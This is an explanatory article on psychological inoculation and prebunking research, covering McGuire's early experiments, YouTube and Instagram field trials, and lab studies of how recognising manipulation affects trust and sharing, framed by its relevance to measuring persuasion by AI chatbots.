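# Measuring AI persuasion: lessons from prebunking and inoculation experiments

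## What is psychological inoculation, and what has it to do with AI persuasion?

Psychological inoculation is a method of making people harder to mislead. Before they meet a misleading message, someone warns them that it is coming and shows them a weakened example of it along with a refutation. The idea dates from the early 1960s and takes its name from vaccination, where a weak dose of a virus prepares the body for a strong one. Many researchers now speak of prebunking, a wider word for anything people receive before they meet misleading content. Inoculation is its best-known form. ("Inoculation prompting", a way of training language models, is unrelated.)

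Inoculation research is relevant to AI because language models have become good persuaders. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes what is probably the largest public test so far. More than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models, and their attitudes ended up about 10 points away from those of a control group on a scale from 0 to 100. An inoculation experiment in its original form also exposes people to a persuasive attempt and measures how far their attitudes move, but it gives some of them a defence first. Researchers have run such experiments for over sixty years and have encountered most of the ways that measuring resistance can go wrong.

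### The two parts of a treatment

The first part of an inoculation treatment is the forewarning, which the older literature calls "threat". It makes people aware that one of their beliefs is open to attack. The warning need not be explicit. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the mere presence of an unexpected counterargument can be enough. The second part is the refutation, in which people read a few weak arguments against their belief and then read what is wrong with them.

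The reasoning behind pairing a threat with a refutation comes from the American psychologist William McGuire. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding opposing arguments. Someone who does this for years becomes very confident in a belief but very easy to talk out of it, much as a person raised in a germ-free room is easily infected. They have no motive to defend the belief, because it has never seemed to be in danger, and no practice in defending it. The threat supplies the motive, while the refutation supplies material for counterarguments and a first round of practice in making them.

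A warning alone may help people resist persuasion. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, cite an earlier review of 12 studies in which messages persuaded warned participants less than unwarned ones. They also cite reviewers who found that the effects of warnings vary widely with their details.

### McGuire's experiments

McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961. They needed beliefs that their participants had never heard questioned, and after much pretesting they found them among common beliefs about health, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal and get a yearly chest X-ray, that penicillin has been a great benefit to mankind, and that mental illness is not contagious. More than three quarters of the students they sampled rated such statements 15 on a 15-point scale of agreement.

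The experiment then ran in two sessions. In the first, students read or wrote a defence of a belief. Supportive defences contained only arguments for the belief, while refutational defences, the inoculation in the strict sense, contained arguments against it and answers to them. Two days later, the students read a message attacking the belief, then rated how far they still agreed with the belief.

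*Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) reports a mean rating of 12.62 for beliefs that were neither defended nor attacked. An attack without any prior defence lowered the mean to 6.64. With a supportive defence beforehand, it fell to 7.39, hardly better than with no defence, while with a refutational defence it fell only to about 10. The refutational defence, which is the inoculation, therefore prevented more than half of the drop.

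McGuire's other 1961 paper reports a further experiment with 168 students at the University of Illinois, this time in a single two-hour session. He presented it as a test of analytic thinking so that nobody would suspect an interest in their opinions. Students had five minutes to read each passage of about 600 words and underline its crucial clauses. Unlike the earlier experiment, this one varied the content of the attack. For the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year, for example, a defence might refute the objections that this would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The attack then either repeated those two objections or raised new ones, such as that yearly visits breed hypochondria.

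These are the mean beliefs, on the 15-point scale, where the defence came before the attack:

| Defence | No attack | Attack with the arguments already refuted | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 12.40 | 11.68 | 11.30 |
| Refutational, then supportive | 12.85 | 11.35 | 11.19 |

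Refutation alone gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had dealt with and none against new ones. Combining it with supportive arguments protected the belief reasonably well against both. (The refutation-only group scored higher after an attack on familiar lines than without any attack, which is probably noise, since some cells held as few as 24 ratings.)

The left-hand column matters most for later research. The supportive essay produced the strongest belief straight after the defence but the least resistance to attack. McGuire concluded that the direct strengthening of a belief is "a poor predictor of its immunizing effectiveness". Testing whether a defence works therefore requires attacking the belief afterwards.

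He suspected that inoculation had failed against new arguments because there was no pause before the attack. A person who has just discovered that a belief is vulnerable needs time to collect reasons for it. Experiments with a gap had gone better. Vinson reports that in one with a week between defence and attack, the attack cut belief from 13.23 to 5.73 in students with no defence, but left it at 8.70 in students who had seen refutations of arguments other than those in the attack. The inoculated students also found the attack less credible. There was little evidence that they had collected arguments during the week, as McGuire saw only a weak trend (p < 0.20) towards inoculated students producing more arguments of their own. Motivation and practice remain the classical explanation of inoculation, though some researchers now think memory matters more.

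The premise about unquestioned beliefs is also weaker than it looks. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, asked a class of undergraduates to write arguments against McGuire's truisms and against more disputed statements. They wrote about as many against the truisms as against the disputed statements.

### Does the original result hold up?

McGuire's findings mostly held up when Fransen and colleagues repeated his first experiment with 679 Dutch students and a plan registered in advance. They repeated it because his reports left out too much statistical detail to show how large his effects were. They used two truisms, one on the value of antibiotics and one on investing in education. Students rated their beliefs after the defence, read the attack two to seven days later, and rated them again. Ratings on the 15-point scale fell by 2.22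 points among students without a defence, 2.40 among those with a supportive defence, and 1.40 among those with an inoculation.

When the belief about antibiotics was analysed separately, inoculated students did not differ significantly from those without a defence. Fransen and colleagues suggest that the texts, by then sixty years old, may have lost their credibility. The truisms had also become less widely accepted. In a pilot with 56 students, McGuire's old statements received mean ratings between 6.25 and 11.73, and the main study had to exclude 188 people who agreed too weakly with one of the two beliefs.

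The best-supported result in the field concerns people who already hold a belief firmly and then read an essay against it. McGuire doubted that the result would hold unchanged for controversial beliefs. He also thought it risky to generalise to other kinds of attack, such as one that people seek out themselves or one that comes from a friend. Unlike his experiments, a political conversation with a chatbot involves controversial beliefs, and people often seek it out themselves.

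### From single issues to techniques

McGuire's inoculations were issue-based, meaning that each protected one belief against specific claims. This approach is laborious because someone has to write a new defence for every belief and guess which arguments people will encounter. Technique-based inoculation is meant to avoid this problem by teaching people to spot a method of manipulation on any subject. Someone who has learned that a false dichotomy presents two options as if there were no others should be able to recognise one about vaccines or immigration.

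The format changed along with the content. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested three formats in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. The first was a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, which is issue-based and close to McGuire's essays. The second was *Bad News*, an online game in which players spread made-up misinformation on a simulated social network and learn six common techniques by using them. The third was a short video on emotionally manipulative language, from a series that had already run as advertising on YouTube. Playing the game is active, like writing a defence in McGuire's work, while watching the video is passive, like reading one, but a video is much easier to show to millions of people.

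### What the trials measure

When researchers began inoculating people against techniques, they also changed the outcome they measured, and much of the dispute about prebunking stems from this change. McGuire measured people's attitudes after a persuasive attack. Tests of persuasive AI do the same, with a conversation as the attack. Most modern inoculation trials instead measure whether people can name the technique in a post, or whether they rate misleading posts as less reliable.

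People can have these abilities and still be persuaded. Someone may correctly label a false dichotomy and still become a little more hostile to the policy it was aimed at, while a reader who can't name the trick may be unmoved. Fransen and colleagues make the same objection to technique-based prebunking, arguing that knowing information is misleading may not stop it from influencing a person's beliefs. McGuire's treatment worked on the belief itself, which a lesson about techniques doesn't address.

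Maertens and colleagues found that the climate text and the *Bad News* game had effects of almost the same standardised size immediately after treatment (0.74 and 0.78), which makes it easy to overlook that the two figures measure different things. The first measures what people believed about the scientific consensus after reading a misleading petition, and the second measures how reliable they found misleading content. Only the climate figure comes from an attack on a belief, and it includes more than resistance to that attack. Without inoculation, the petition lowered people's estimate of the consensus by 4.8 percentage points. Among inoculated people, the estimate rose 7.3 points above its starting level. Resistance could at most have kept the estimate where it was, so the text must also have persuaded people directly. This is why Fransen and colleagues want researchers to measure belief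 before the treatment, after it, and again after the attack.

### Terms for the size of an effect

Five terms recur in both literatures.

- The persuasive effect is the shift in attitude after a persuasive conversation, compared with a control conversation on an unrelated subject. If people who discussed a tax with a chatbot end at 60 on a 100-point scale, and people who discussed cooking end at 50, it is 10 points.
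- The resistance effect is the share by which an intervention reduces a persuasive effect. In the Dutch replication inoculation cut the loss of belief from 2.22 points to 1.40, or by 37 per cent.
- Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread between individuals. The same two losses differ by 0.82 points with a standard deviation of about 2, which gives a d of about 0.4. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium.
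- Cohen's h does the same job for two proportions, using the formula h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. If the share of people who name a technique correctly rises from 50 to 60 per cent, h is 0.2.
- The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not it reached them. If half the people assigned to an advertisement never see it, and the other half improve by 10 points, it is 5 points.

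A standardised effect, such as a d of 0.4, measures how far apart two groups are relative to the spread within them. Calculating a resistance effect, which is how much of an attack's effect the treatment removed, also requires knowing how the attack affected people without a defence.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. An inoculation protects people when it makes them resist a deceptive appeal, but harms them when it makes them resist a sound argument. Researchers cannot tell these two effects apart with a simple measure of attitude change.

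It also affects which defence could work. Technique-based inoculation prepares people for tricks such as emotional language or scapegoating. McGuire's attacks contained few of these. They were sober essays full of what looked like facts, and he told his students afterwards that he had written them without any necessary regard for the evidence. Language models seem to persuade in a similar way. Simon reports that in the large UK test, models that included more factual claims in their answers were more persuasive. A reader watching for loaded language would find little to object to in such an answer, even if some of the claims were false.

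## How did the field trials measure resistance to manipulation?

Participants in laboratory studies are paid to watch an inoculation video to the end, but on YouTube or Instagram the same video is an advertisement that most people skip. Researchers have published two trials of what viewers learn under these conditions, one on YouTube in the United States and one on Instagram in the United Kingdom. Google has also run larger campaigns in Europe and Indonesia and surveyed some of the viewers. All of these mainly measured whether people could recognize a manipulation technique, using one multiple-choice question per person, and none then tested whether a viewer's belief withstood an attack.

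### The YouTube trial

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five short animated videos with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. For the YouTube trial they chose two that had worked reliably in the laboratory, one on emotionally manipulative language and one on false dichotomies. Over 15 days, YouTube played them as advertisements to about 5.4 million English-speaking adults in the United States who had recently watched a political or news video. Users could skip the advertisement. About 967,000 people, or 18 per cent, watched for at least 30 seconds, and the researchers counted only these viewers as treated.

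Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30 per cent of the treated users a single voluntary question with a made-up headline and four possible answers. For a headline with emotional language, the options were a command, emotional language, a false dichotomy, or none of these. The median gap between video and answer was 18.4 hours. The question was answered by 22,632 people, 11,432 of them treated. About 290,000 treated users got the question (30 per cent of 967,000), so roughly 4 per cent of them answered it.

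The researchers wrote three headlines for each video, and each person saw only one of the six. Treated users did better than controls by these amounts:

| Video | Headline, in short | Cohen's h | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | An airline's "heartwarming" treatment of its passengers | 0.01 | 0.757 |
| Emotional language | A sick pensioner who begged for help in hospital | 0.09 | 0.023 |
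| Emotional language | A "horrific" TV show that inspires dangerous stunts | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| False dichotomies | Either improve education or deal with crime | 0.21 | < 0.001 |
| False dichotomies | Caffeine works for four hours or not at all | 0.06 | 0.073 |
| False dichotomies | People are part of the solution or part of the problem | 0.13 | < 0.001 |

Across all six headlines, the effect size h was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had registered before the trial as the smallest effect of interest. The result was still highly statistically significant because there were so many answers. The effect was 0.13 for the false-dichotomy video, above the threshold, but only 0.05 for the emotional-language video.

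An h of 0.09 corresponds to a difference of at most 4.5 percentage points, which fits the gain of "about 5%" that Roozenbeek and colleagues report. The University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* compares this gain with Google's figure for YouTube advertising, which typically raises brand awareness by no more than 1 per cent in surveys of under 45,000 users. The videos did well by that comparison, but the registered minimum is the fairer test because brand advertising isn't meant to teach anything.

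The results depend heavily on the headline. If the researchers had tested only the headline about education and crime, they would have reported an effect more than twice as large, and with only the airline headline they would have found no effect. The airline headline may have shown no effect because it is warm. The researchers built the video around outrage and anger, so viewers may have learned to look for angry language.

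All six headlines contained a manipulation technique. The researchers left out neutral ones partly because every extra question made the campaign more expensive. As a result, someone whom the video had prompted to answer "emotional language" to any headline would have scored as well as someone who had learned to recognise it.

The control group was made up of YouTube users who met the same selection criteria, had similar demographics, and received one of the questions without having seen either video. The treated users had let an advertisement run for 30 seconds before answering the survey. YouTube chose at random which treated users to question, but the users decided whether to watch. Matching on demographics cannot remove differences in patience or curiosity about the subject, and even a modest difference matters when the whole effect is under five points.

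### The Instagram trial

The newer trial found a much larger effect. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, made a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, with an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer" as the weakened example. In February 2025 it reached 375,597 Instagram users in the UK aged 18 to 34. Only the 45,285 users (12 per cent) who watched at least half of it, about ten seconds, could take part in the test.

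Between one and ten days later, these users saw a poll in their feed that showed a headline and asked whether it used fearmongering (the correct answer) or a false dilemma. The researchers aimed for about 400 answers per group and collected 403 in each. In the treated group, 240 users (59.6 per cent) answered correctly, compared with 154 (38.2 per cent) in the control group. The difference was 21 points (95 per cent confidence interval 14.6 to 28.0), an effect size of 0.43 by Cohen's h.

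Instagram's advertising system doesn't let researchers assign people to groups at random, so van der Linden and colleagues used birth months instead. Users who had given April, July or October as their month of birth went into the control group and never received the video. This is a sensible substitute, as there is no obvious reason why people born in April should be better or worse at spotting manipulation than people born in June. (Van der Linden and colleagues describe the earlier YouTube trial as randomised, but the original paper describes a matched control group.)

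### Why does the second effect look almost five times larger?

Both trials tested short videos on a real platform and counted only people who had watched a good part of one. They differ in most other respects:

| | YouTube | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who received the advertisement | about 5.4 million | 375,597 |
| Minimum viewing time | 30 seconds | half of 19 seconds |
| Share who watched that long | 18% | 12% |
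| Time until the question | up to 24 hours | 1 to 10 days |
| Possible answers | 4 | 2 |
| Headlines tested | 6 | 1 |
| Total answers | 22,632 | 806 |
| Cohen's h | 0.09 | 0.43 |

The contrast is larger than the overall figures show, because the Instagram video was about emotional manipulation and the YouTube video on the same subject had an effect size (h) of only 0.05. Instagram users also watched for less time and were questioned after a longer delay. If the two figures measured the same thing, less viewing and a longer delay would have produced more than eight times the effect.

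Much of the difference probably comes from the number of answer options. With two options, a viewer who faintly remembers that the advertisement involved frightening headlines can choose correctly. On YouTube, the same viewer would also have had to reject "a command" and "none of these".

The controls' score also suggests a problem. People who know nothing about a subject get a two-option question right about half the time, but the controls were right only 38 per cent of the time, which is far too low to be chance with 403 answers. The pilot had a similar result, with 26 of 69 controls right. Scores this far below 50 per cent mean something was drawing people to the wrong answer. Van der Linden and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that Instagram users are poor at recognising emotional manipulation, but a lack of skill would only bring the score down to about 50 per cent.

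The wording may have done so, since "false dilemma" contains the word "false" and the poll was about misleading news. The layout is another possible cause. The researchers put the correct answer on the left so that people would have to choose it on purpose, which implies that careless taps tend to land on the right, where they counted as errors. Whatever the cause, 12 of the 21 points in the gap lie below the 50% expected from guessing, and treated users scored less than 10 points above it.

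Using a single headline adds to the uncertainty. The six YouTube headlines produced effects between 0.01 and 0.21 with the same method, so an effect measured with one headline may depend heavily on that headline. The Instagram trial was also small. Van der Linden and colleagues based its sample size on effects from the YouTube paper, but 400 answers per group give a 90 per cent chance of detecting an h of about 0.23, which is larger than the effect for any YouTube headline. Detecting an h of 0.09 with the same probability would have taken roughly 2,600 answers per group.

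### Who answered the poll?

Selection could also explain part of the gap. Treated users had watched half of an advertisement about manipulation and then chosen to answer a poll, while controls had only chosen to answer the poll. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that more motivated people may be more likely to watch the video, but they state that any bias from people opting in to the poll is "symmetrical between the control and treatment groups".

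The response rates make this hard to accept. Of 45,285 treated users, 403 answered, or 0.89 per cent, while the researchers report a rate of 0.34 per cent for the controls. Treated users were therefore 2.6 times as likely to answer. The reported control rate fits the appendix, which gives the number of controls as 118,137. The main text gives 188,137, probably a misprint, which would lower the control rate to 0.21 per cent and make treated users more than four times as likely to answer. The two groups contributed the same number of answers only because the researchers aimed for about 400 from each and drew the controls from a much larger pool.

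Either the video made people more willing to answer polls about manipulation, or people who watch advertisements also tend to answer polls. Either way, the treated users who answered were a different kind of sample from the controls who did. Meta, which owns Instagram, makes this worse by showing advertisements to the people its algorithm predicts will respond.

Treated users clicked on a link below the poll to learn more about inoculation about three times as often per showing of the poll as control users (0.31 against 0.11 per cent). They also answered the poll almost three times as often, so the number of clicks per 100 answers was similar in the two groups (36 in the treated group and 32 in the control group). Van der Linden and colleagues see the higher click rate as a sign that the video made people look for information, but it may largely reflect a treated group that reacts more to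 everything in its feed.

### The five-month result

In July 2025 the researchers polled both groups again. Of 244 treated users, 66.4 per cent answered correctly, compared with 44.0 per cent of 432 controls, a gap of 22 percentage points and an h of 0.45. The researchers could not tell whether any of these people had also answered in February, but thought it unlikely given how many users they had polled.

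The effect of a 19-second video appeared to last five months without fading. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single technique is easier to remember than several. They also note that the number of answers fell in the treated group but not in the control group, so the treated people who still responded may have been unusually motivated.

Selection would also produce a lasting difference, because memory of an advertisement normally fades but differences between people who watch advertisements and people in general do not. The treated users in July came from the same list of people who had watched half the video, so they would still have had any advantage they brought with them in February. A result that doesn't fade is therefore weaker evidence of learning than it seems, especially as earlier research found that the effect of the longer emotional-language video on technique recognition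 declined within 48 hours.

The video very likely caused some of the gap, since similar videos improve technique recognition in laboratory experiments with random assignment. The Instagram data are not enough to determine how much, because the control group is a poor guide to how the same 403 people would have answered without the video.

### Measuring everyone, or only those who watched

Both trials used an as-treated analysis, which compares people who received a treatment with people who did not. An intention-to-treat analysis would also count those who scrolled past the video. The choice matters far more in advertising than in the laboratory, where nearly everyone watches.

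An intention-to-treat analysis would have included all Instagram users whose birth months were assigned to treatment, whether or not they watched the video. Birth month split users almost at random, so this would have kept the groups comparable. The researchers instead polled only the people in the treatment group who had watched, and lost most of that benefit. They explain that they saw little point in testing people who had not seen the video, and that including them can dilute an effect until it is undetectable.

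If the video caused a 21-point improvement among the 12 per cent who watched it and had no effect on the other 88 per cent, the average improvement among everyone who received it would be 0.12 × 21, or about 2.5 points. The same calculation for YouTube gives 0.18 × 4.5, or about 0.8 points. Both averages are too high to the extent that selection inflated the original figures.

Detecting a difference of 2.6 points with the same reliability would take about 7,500 answers per group instead of 400. At the response rate of the Instagram controls, the researchers would have had to poll more than two million people in each group, so they had a practical reason for their choice. A larger trial, though, would have let them estimate the effect on watchers by dividing the trial's result by the share of people who watched, without the bias of comparing watchers with everyone else. This works as long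 as the advertisement has no effect on those who skip it.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, ran two trials on Twitter, now X. They assigned long lists of accounts to either a 30-second version of the emotional-language video or a control video about how children learn, then compared what the two groups posted. For privacy reasons, the platform targeted only about 30 per cent of the people on a list and filled the remaining places with similar users. About a quarter of the targeted users saw the video, so at most 7.5 per cent of the people in the analysis had received the treatment, and the researchers could not identify them.

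At that level of exposure, an effect shrinks to about a thirteenth of its size, and detecting it takes nearly 180 times as many people, because the sample needed grows with the square of the dilution. The Twitter trials found no reliable effect. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues attribute this to the lack of exposure and do not conclude that the video has no effect on behaviour. When they shortened the period they analysed from several days to an hour on either side of the launch, significant differences appeared and disappeared, and some changed direction, so a researcher who looked at only one period could have reported a success or a failure depending on which one they chose.

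The control video was the best feature of these trials, and a future Instagram trial could use one too. If controls also received a 19-second advertisement, on a neutral subject, and the researchers polled only those who had watched half of it, both groups would have passed the same two filters. The comparison would still be imperfect, since a video about manipulation may hold the attention of different people than a neutral one, but it would remove most of the selection bias without requiring millions of users.

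### What Google's campaigns measured

Jigsaw began running prebunking advertisements on a national scale in 2022, starting in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Jigsaw's *Defanging Disinformation Campaigns in Central & Eastern Europe* describes six videos against two claims about Ukrainian refugees: that they were to blame for the rising cost of living and that they were violent. Within two weeks the campaign had reached nearly a quarter of Poles and a third of Czechs and Slovaks. The account covers the campaign's effect in one sentence, which reports that a survey found viewers better able to spot disinformation tactics after watching but gives no figure for the improvement. Fortune (2023) reported that by February 2023 Google was preparing a similar campaign for Germany based on these results.

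The German campaign ran from June to August 2023. Its videos taught people aged 18 to 55 to recognise fearmongering, whataboutism and decontextualisation (presenting material out of context). They avoided divisive subjects such as the war in Ukraine, energy and Covid-19. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Disinformation in Ukraine*, a report by the company that ran several of these campaigns with Jigsaw, gives the average "lift" in Germany as 5.4 per cent. Lift is the share of viewers who name the technique correctly minus the share of controls who do. The average was 1.8 per cent for Indonesia in 2023, 1.5 per cent for five EU countries in 2024, and 8.7 per cent for Ukraine in 2024.

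Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* gives more detail on the EU campaign. Within 48 hours of seeing one of three videos, a random sample of 304,565 YouTube viewers in Germany, France, Italy and Poland received an invitation to answer one question about the technique the video covered. The control groups had not seen the videos. The average lift was 1.53 per cent. One video had no effect in Germany, and two had none in Poland.

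Moonshot concludes from this that at least 1.5 million viewers became better at recognising manipulation. It multiplied the lift for each video by the number of people the video had reached, which assumes that everyone reached gained as much as the people who answered the survey. The YouTube trial gives reason to doubt that, since four fifths of its audience had left before the 30-second mark. Moonshot also treats a difference measured within two days as a lasting improvement in individuals.

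Moonshot then checked the result with an online experiment on more than 19,000 people aged 45 and over in 12 EU countries. After dividing the experimental results by six, it found an average improvement of 1.61 per cent, very close to the 1.53 per cent from YouTube. It took this factor from a comparison of other behavioural interventions in and outside the laboratory, and from the earlier YouTube trial, where laboratory effects had been five to six times the field effect. The agreement is consistent with that ratio, but it cannot independently confirm the campaign's effect because it depends on dividing by six.

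The highest lift in any of these campaigns, 17.8 per cent, came from a Ukrainian video on astroturfing, the practice of faking a grassroots movement. Moonshot suggests that the video gave people a useful label for something they already knew well. This is plausible, and it shows how much scores on a multiple-choice question can depend on vocabulary. Ukrainians who had long been suspicious of fake supporters online could not pick "astroturfing" from a list until they learned the word. Learning it would raise their scores sharply even if they were no harder to fool than before.

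Comparisons between the campaigns are therefore risky. Moonshot credits the Ukrainian result to humour, local influencers and a message of solidarity, but the techniques and audiences also differed between campaigns. Moonshot helped to run the campaigns it evaluated. Jigsaw funded the Instagram trial, and one of its employees was among the researchers on the YouTube trial. These ties don't make the numbers wrong, but independent researchers have yet to run a comparable trial.

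### What a platform's survey tool can measure

YouTube's questions came from its Brand Lift survey, which advertisers use to find out whether people remember a product. The survey can reach tens of thousands of people who are using the platform normally and don't think of themselves as study participants, which few laboratories can match. Even a difference of a few points is easy to detect in a sample that large. The survey is well suited to comparing two versions of a video, because the people who watch and answer are then likely to be similar in both groups.

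In the field trials, each person answered one question by choosing from a short list, so researchers could not use rating scales, test the same person on both misleading and sound headlines, or measure an attitude before and after the video. Instagram's poll allows only two answers. YouTube doesn't release data on what people go on to watch, so the researchers could not see whether users shown the video spent less time on misleading videos.

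Jigsaw, the University of Cambridge and BBC Media Action discuss the same problem in *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, written for organisations planning their own campaigns. They call behavioural data the most direct measure of real-world impact but warn that platforms usually have to grant access to it. They also say that only a properly randomised controlled trial can show definitively whether a campaign works, a standard that neither the YouTube nor the Instagram trial met.

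Researchers could overcome some of these limits with more money or a different question. They could show neutral headlines to some users and misleading ones to others to test, at group level, whether the video makes people call everything manipulative. They could also bring the measure closer to belief by asking whether a headline is reliable, as van der Linden and colleagues suggest for future work.

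A test in McGuire's sense is harder to run this way, because it needs an attack on a belief as well as a defence. Researchers would have to pay a platform to show people a misleading message and then ask what they thought. They can't ask users for consent through Instagram's poll. The ethics committee for the 2025 trial accepted this for a harmless quiz about a made-up headline, but the lack of consent would be much harder to justify in a serious attempt to mislead people.

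## Does spotting a manipulation technique change what people believe or share?

Supporters of technique-based inoculation expect that a viewer who recognises a manipulation technique in a post will trust the post less, then believe its claim less, and finally act differently, for example by not sharing it. Researchers can measure each of these steps in a laboratory study because they can ask each participant many questions. In the best data available, the effect on trust is less than half as large as the effect on recognition, and the effect on sharing is smaller still. Whether inoculation also changes belief depends partly on how often the technique accompanies a false claim.

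### From recognition to trust and sharing

Before their YouTube trial, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested each of their five videos online with about 1,080 Americans. Participants watched either a 90-second inoculation video or a video about freezer burn, then read ten made-up social media posts. On seven-point scales, they rated how far they agreed that each post used the manipulation technique, that they were confident in this judgement, that the post was trustworthy, and that they would share it.

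Every manipulative post had a neutral version, similar in length and content but without the technique. Participants saw one of the two at random, so they rated about five posts of each kind. The researchers blacked out names and profile pictures and chose topics the videos had not covered. They measured discernment as the difference between a person's average ratings of neutral and manipulative posts. Unlike on YouTube, participants could not score well by calling every post manipulative.

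The videos improved discernment by these amounts (Cohen's d):

| Video | Recognising the technique | Trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.11 (n.s.) |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

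(n.s. = not statistically significant)

On average, inoculation videos affect trust 42 per cent as much as they affect recognition of the technique, and sharing 33 per cent as much. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen viewer of an inoculation video would score higher than a randomly chosen control 64 times in 100 at recognising the technique, but only 55 times in 100 at deciding what to share, compared with 50 if the video had no effect. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, reports a similar effect on sharing discernment, with a d of 0.18 across eight studies.

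These percentages are only a rough guide to how much of the effect carries over at each step. A standardised effect shrinks when a measure is noisy, and willingness to share probably varies between people for many reasons unrelated to manipulation. It is harder to explain the incoherence video this way, because it had the second-largest effect on recognition and the smallest on sharing. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that the incoherence and scapegoating videos had smaller effects because the control group was already better at spotting those techniques. That may be true of scapegoating, but the incoherence video improved recognition a great deal, and the improvement hardly carried over to sharing.

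On YouTube, recognition of the manipulation technique rose by only 0.09 (Cohen's h), so an effect a third as large would be about 0.03. A study would need more than 20,000 people per group, all of whom had watched the video, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

### Did the questions prompt the answers?

Someone who has just rated a post as manipulative may feel obliged to say that they would not share it. To check this, Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the emotional-language study a year later with 1,068 people and varied the order of the questions. One group rated manipulativeness first, another trustworthiness, and another willingness to share.

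The order made no significant difference, and the video improved all three kinds of discernment in every group. The effects were larger than the first time, at 0.67 for recognition, 0.44 for trustworthiness and 0.34 for sharing. The same video can evidently produce quite different effect sizes in two similar samples.

The check is weaker than it looks because each participant answered the same three questions about all ten posts. By the second post, even people who answered the sharing question first knew that a question about manipulation would follow. A stricter test would ask some participants only about sharing.

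### From trust to belief

Roozenbeek and colleagues did not design their manipulative posts to be false, so their results can't show whether viewers ended up with fewer false beliefs. Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in five studies with 7,286 people, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Two of the researchers, Beth Goldberg of Jigsaw and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, had also worked on the YouTube trial.

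The researchers took headlines based on real news, some true and some false, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. In an example ScienceBlog gives about New York's vaccine mandate for its workers, the emotional version opened with "Thousands being forced to take the jab". The inoculation video again helped people identify emotional manipulation, but it did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

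There is a simple reason why it might not. Suppose a video lowers belief in emotionally worded headlines by an amount δ and leaves other headlines alone. If a share f of false headlines and a share t of true headlines are emotional, then truth discernment improves by

δ × (f − t).

When emotional wording is equally common in true and false headlines, the gain in discernment is zero, however well people have learned to spot it. If 60 per cent of false headlines and 40 per cent of true ones are emotional, the gain is a fifth of δ. In the studies with neutral twins, every manipulative post used the technique and no neutral post did, so the gain was the whole of δ.

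The result of a truth test therefore depends on the mix of headlines. Van der Linden and colleagues cite several studies in which misinformation contained more negative emotion than other content, so f is probably larger than t in ordinary news feeds. A video about emotional language might improve truth discernment somewhat even if viewers ignored whether headlines were true. The gain would be smaller than one would expect from the change in trust.

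Pennycook and colleagues did get an improvement when they combined the video with an accuracy prompt, which is a reminder to think about whether content is true. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes the usual form of the prompt, in which people rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline before they see anything else. The prompt is based on the idea that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy, even though they care about it. In an interview, *Gordon Pennycook on how to improve a prebunking technique*, Pennycook says people deciding what to share tend to ask whether it is important or makes them look good, and think less about whether it is true.

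Accuracy prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines across 20 US experiments, according to *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*. However, in the eight experiments with repeated attention checks, the prompts had no significant effect on the third of participants who failed most of the checks. This is a problem for any treatment meant for people who are scrolling, because they may not be paying close attention.

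The combined treatment worked by increasing belief in true headlines. This is a benefit, since people who wrongly reject accurate news are also misinformed. But the chain instead predicts that people who learn to recognize manipulation will believe false claims less.

### Sharing in a simulated feed

Researchers have also built mock social media platforms to see what people do when nobody asks them to rate anything. Two such projects reached opposite conclusions.

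McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 30 posts to 2,430 people in the UK. Half were misinformation that had circulated on real platforms, such as a video recommending hydrogen peroxide as a cancer treatment. Before seeing the posts, the inoculated group read a warning and a checklist of things to consider, such as who had posted them and whether the images looked altered. They then picked the three features that mattered most to them.

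Inoculated people liked or loved misinformation about half as often as controls did. They also liked or loved legitimate posts 15 per cent less often. Warning labels like Facebook's, placed on nine of the 15 misleading posts, cut likes for misinformation by only a quarter, but they didn't reduce engagement with legitimate posts.

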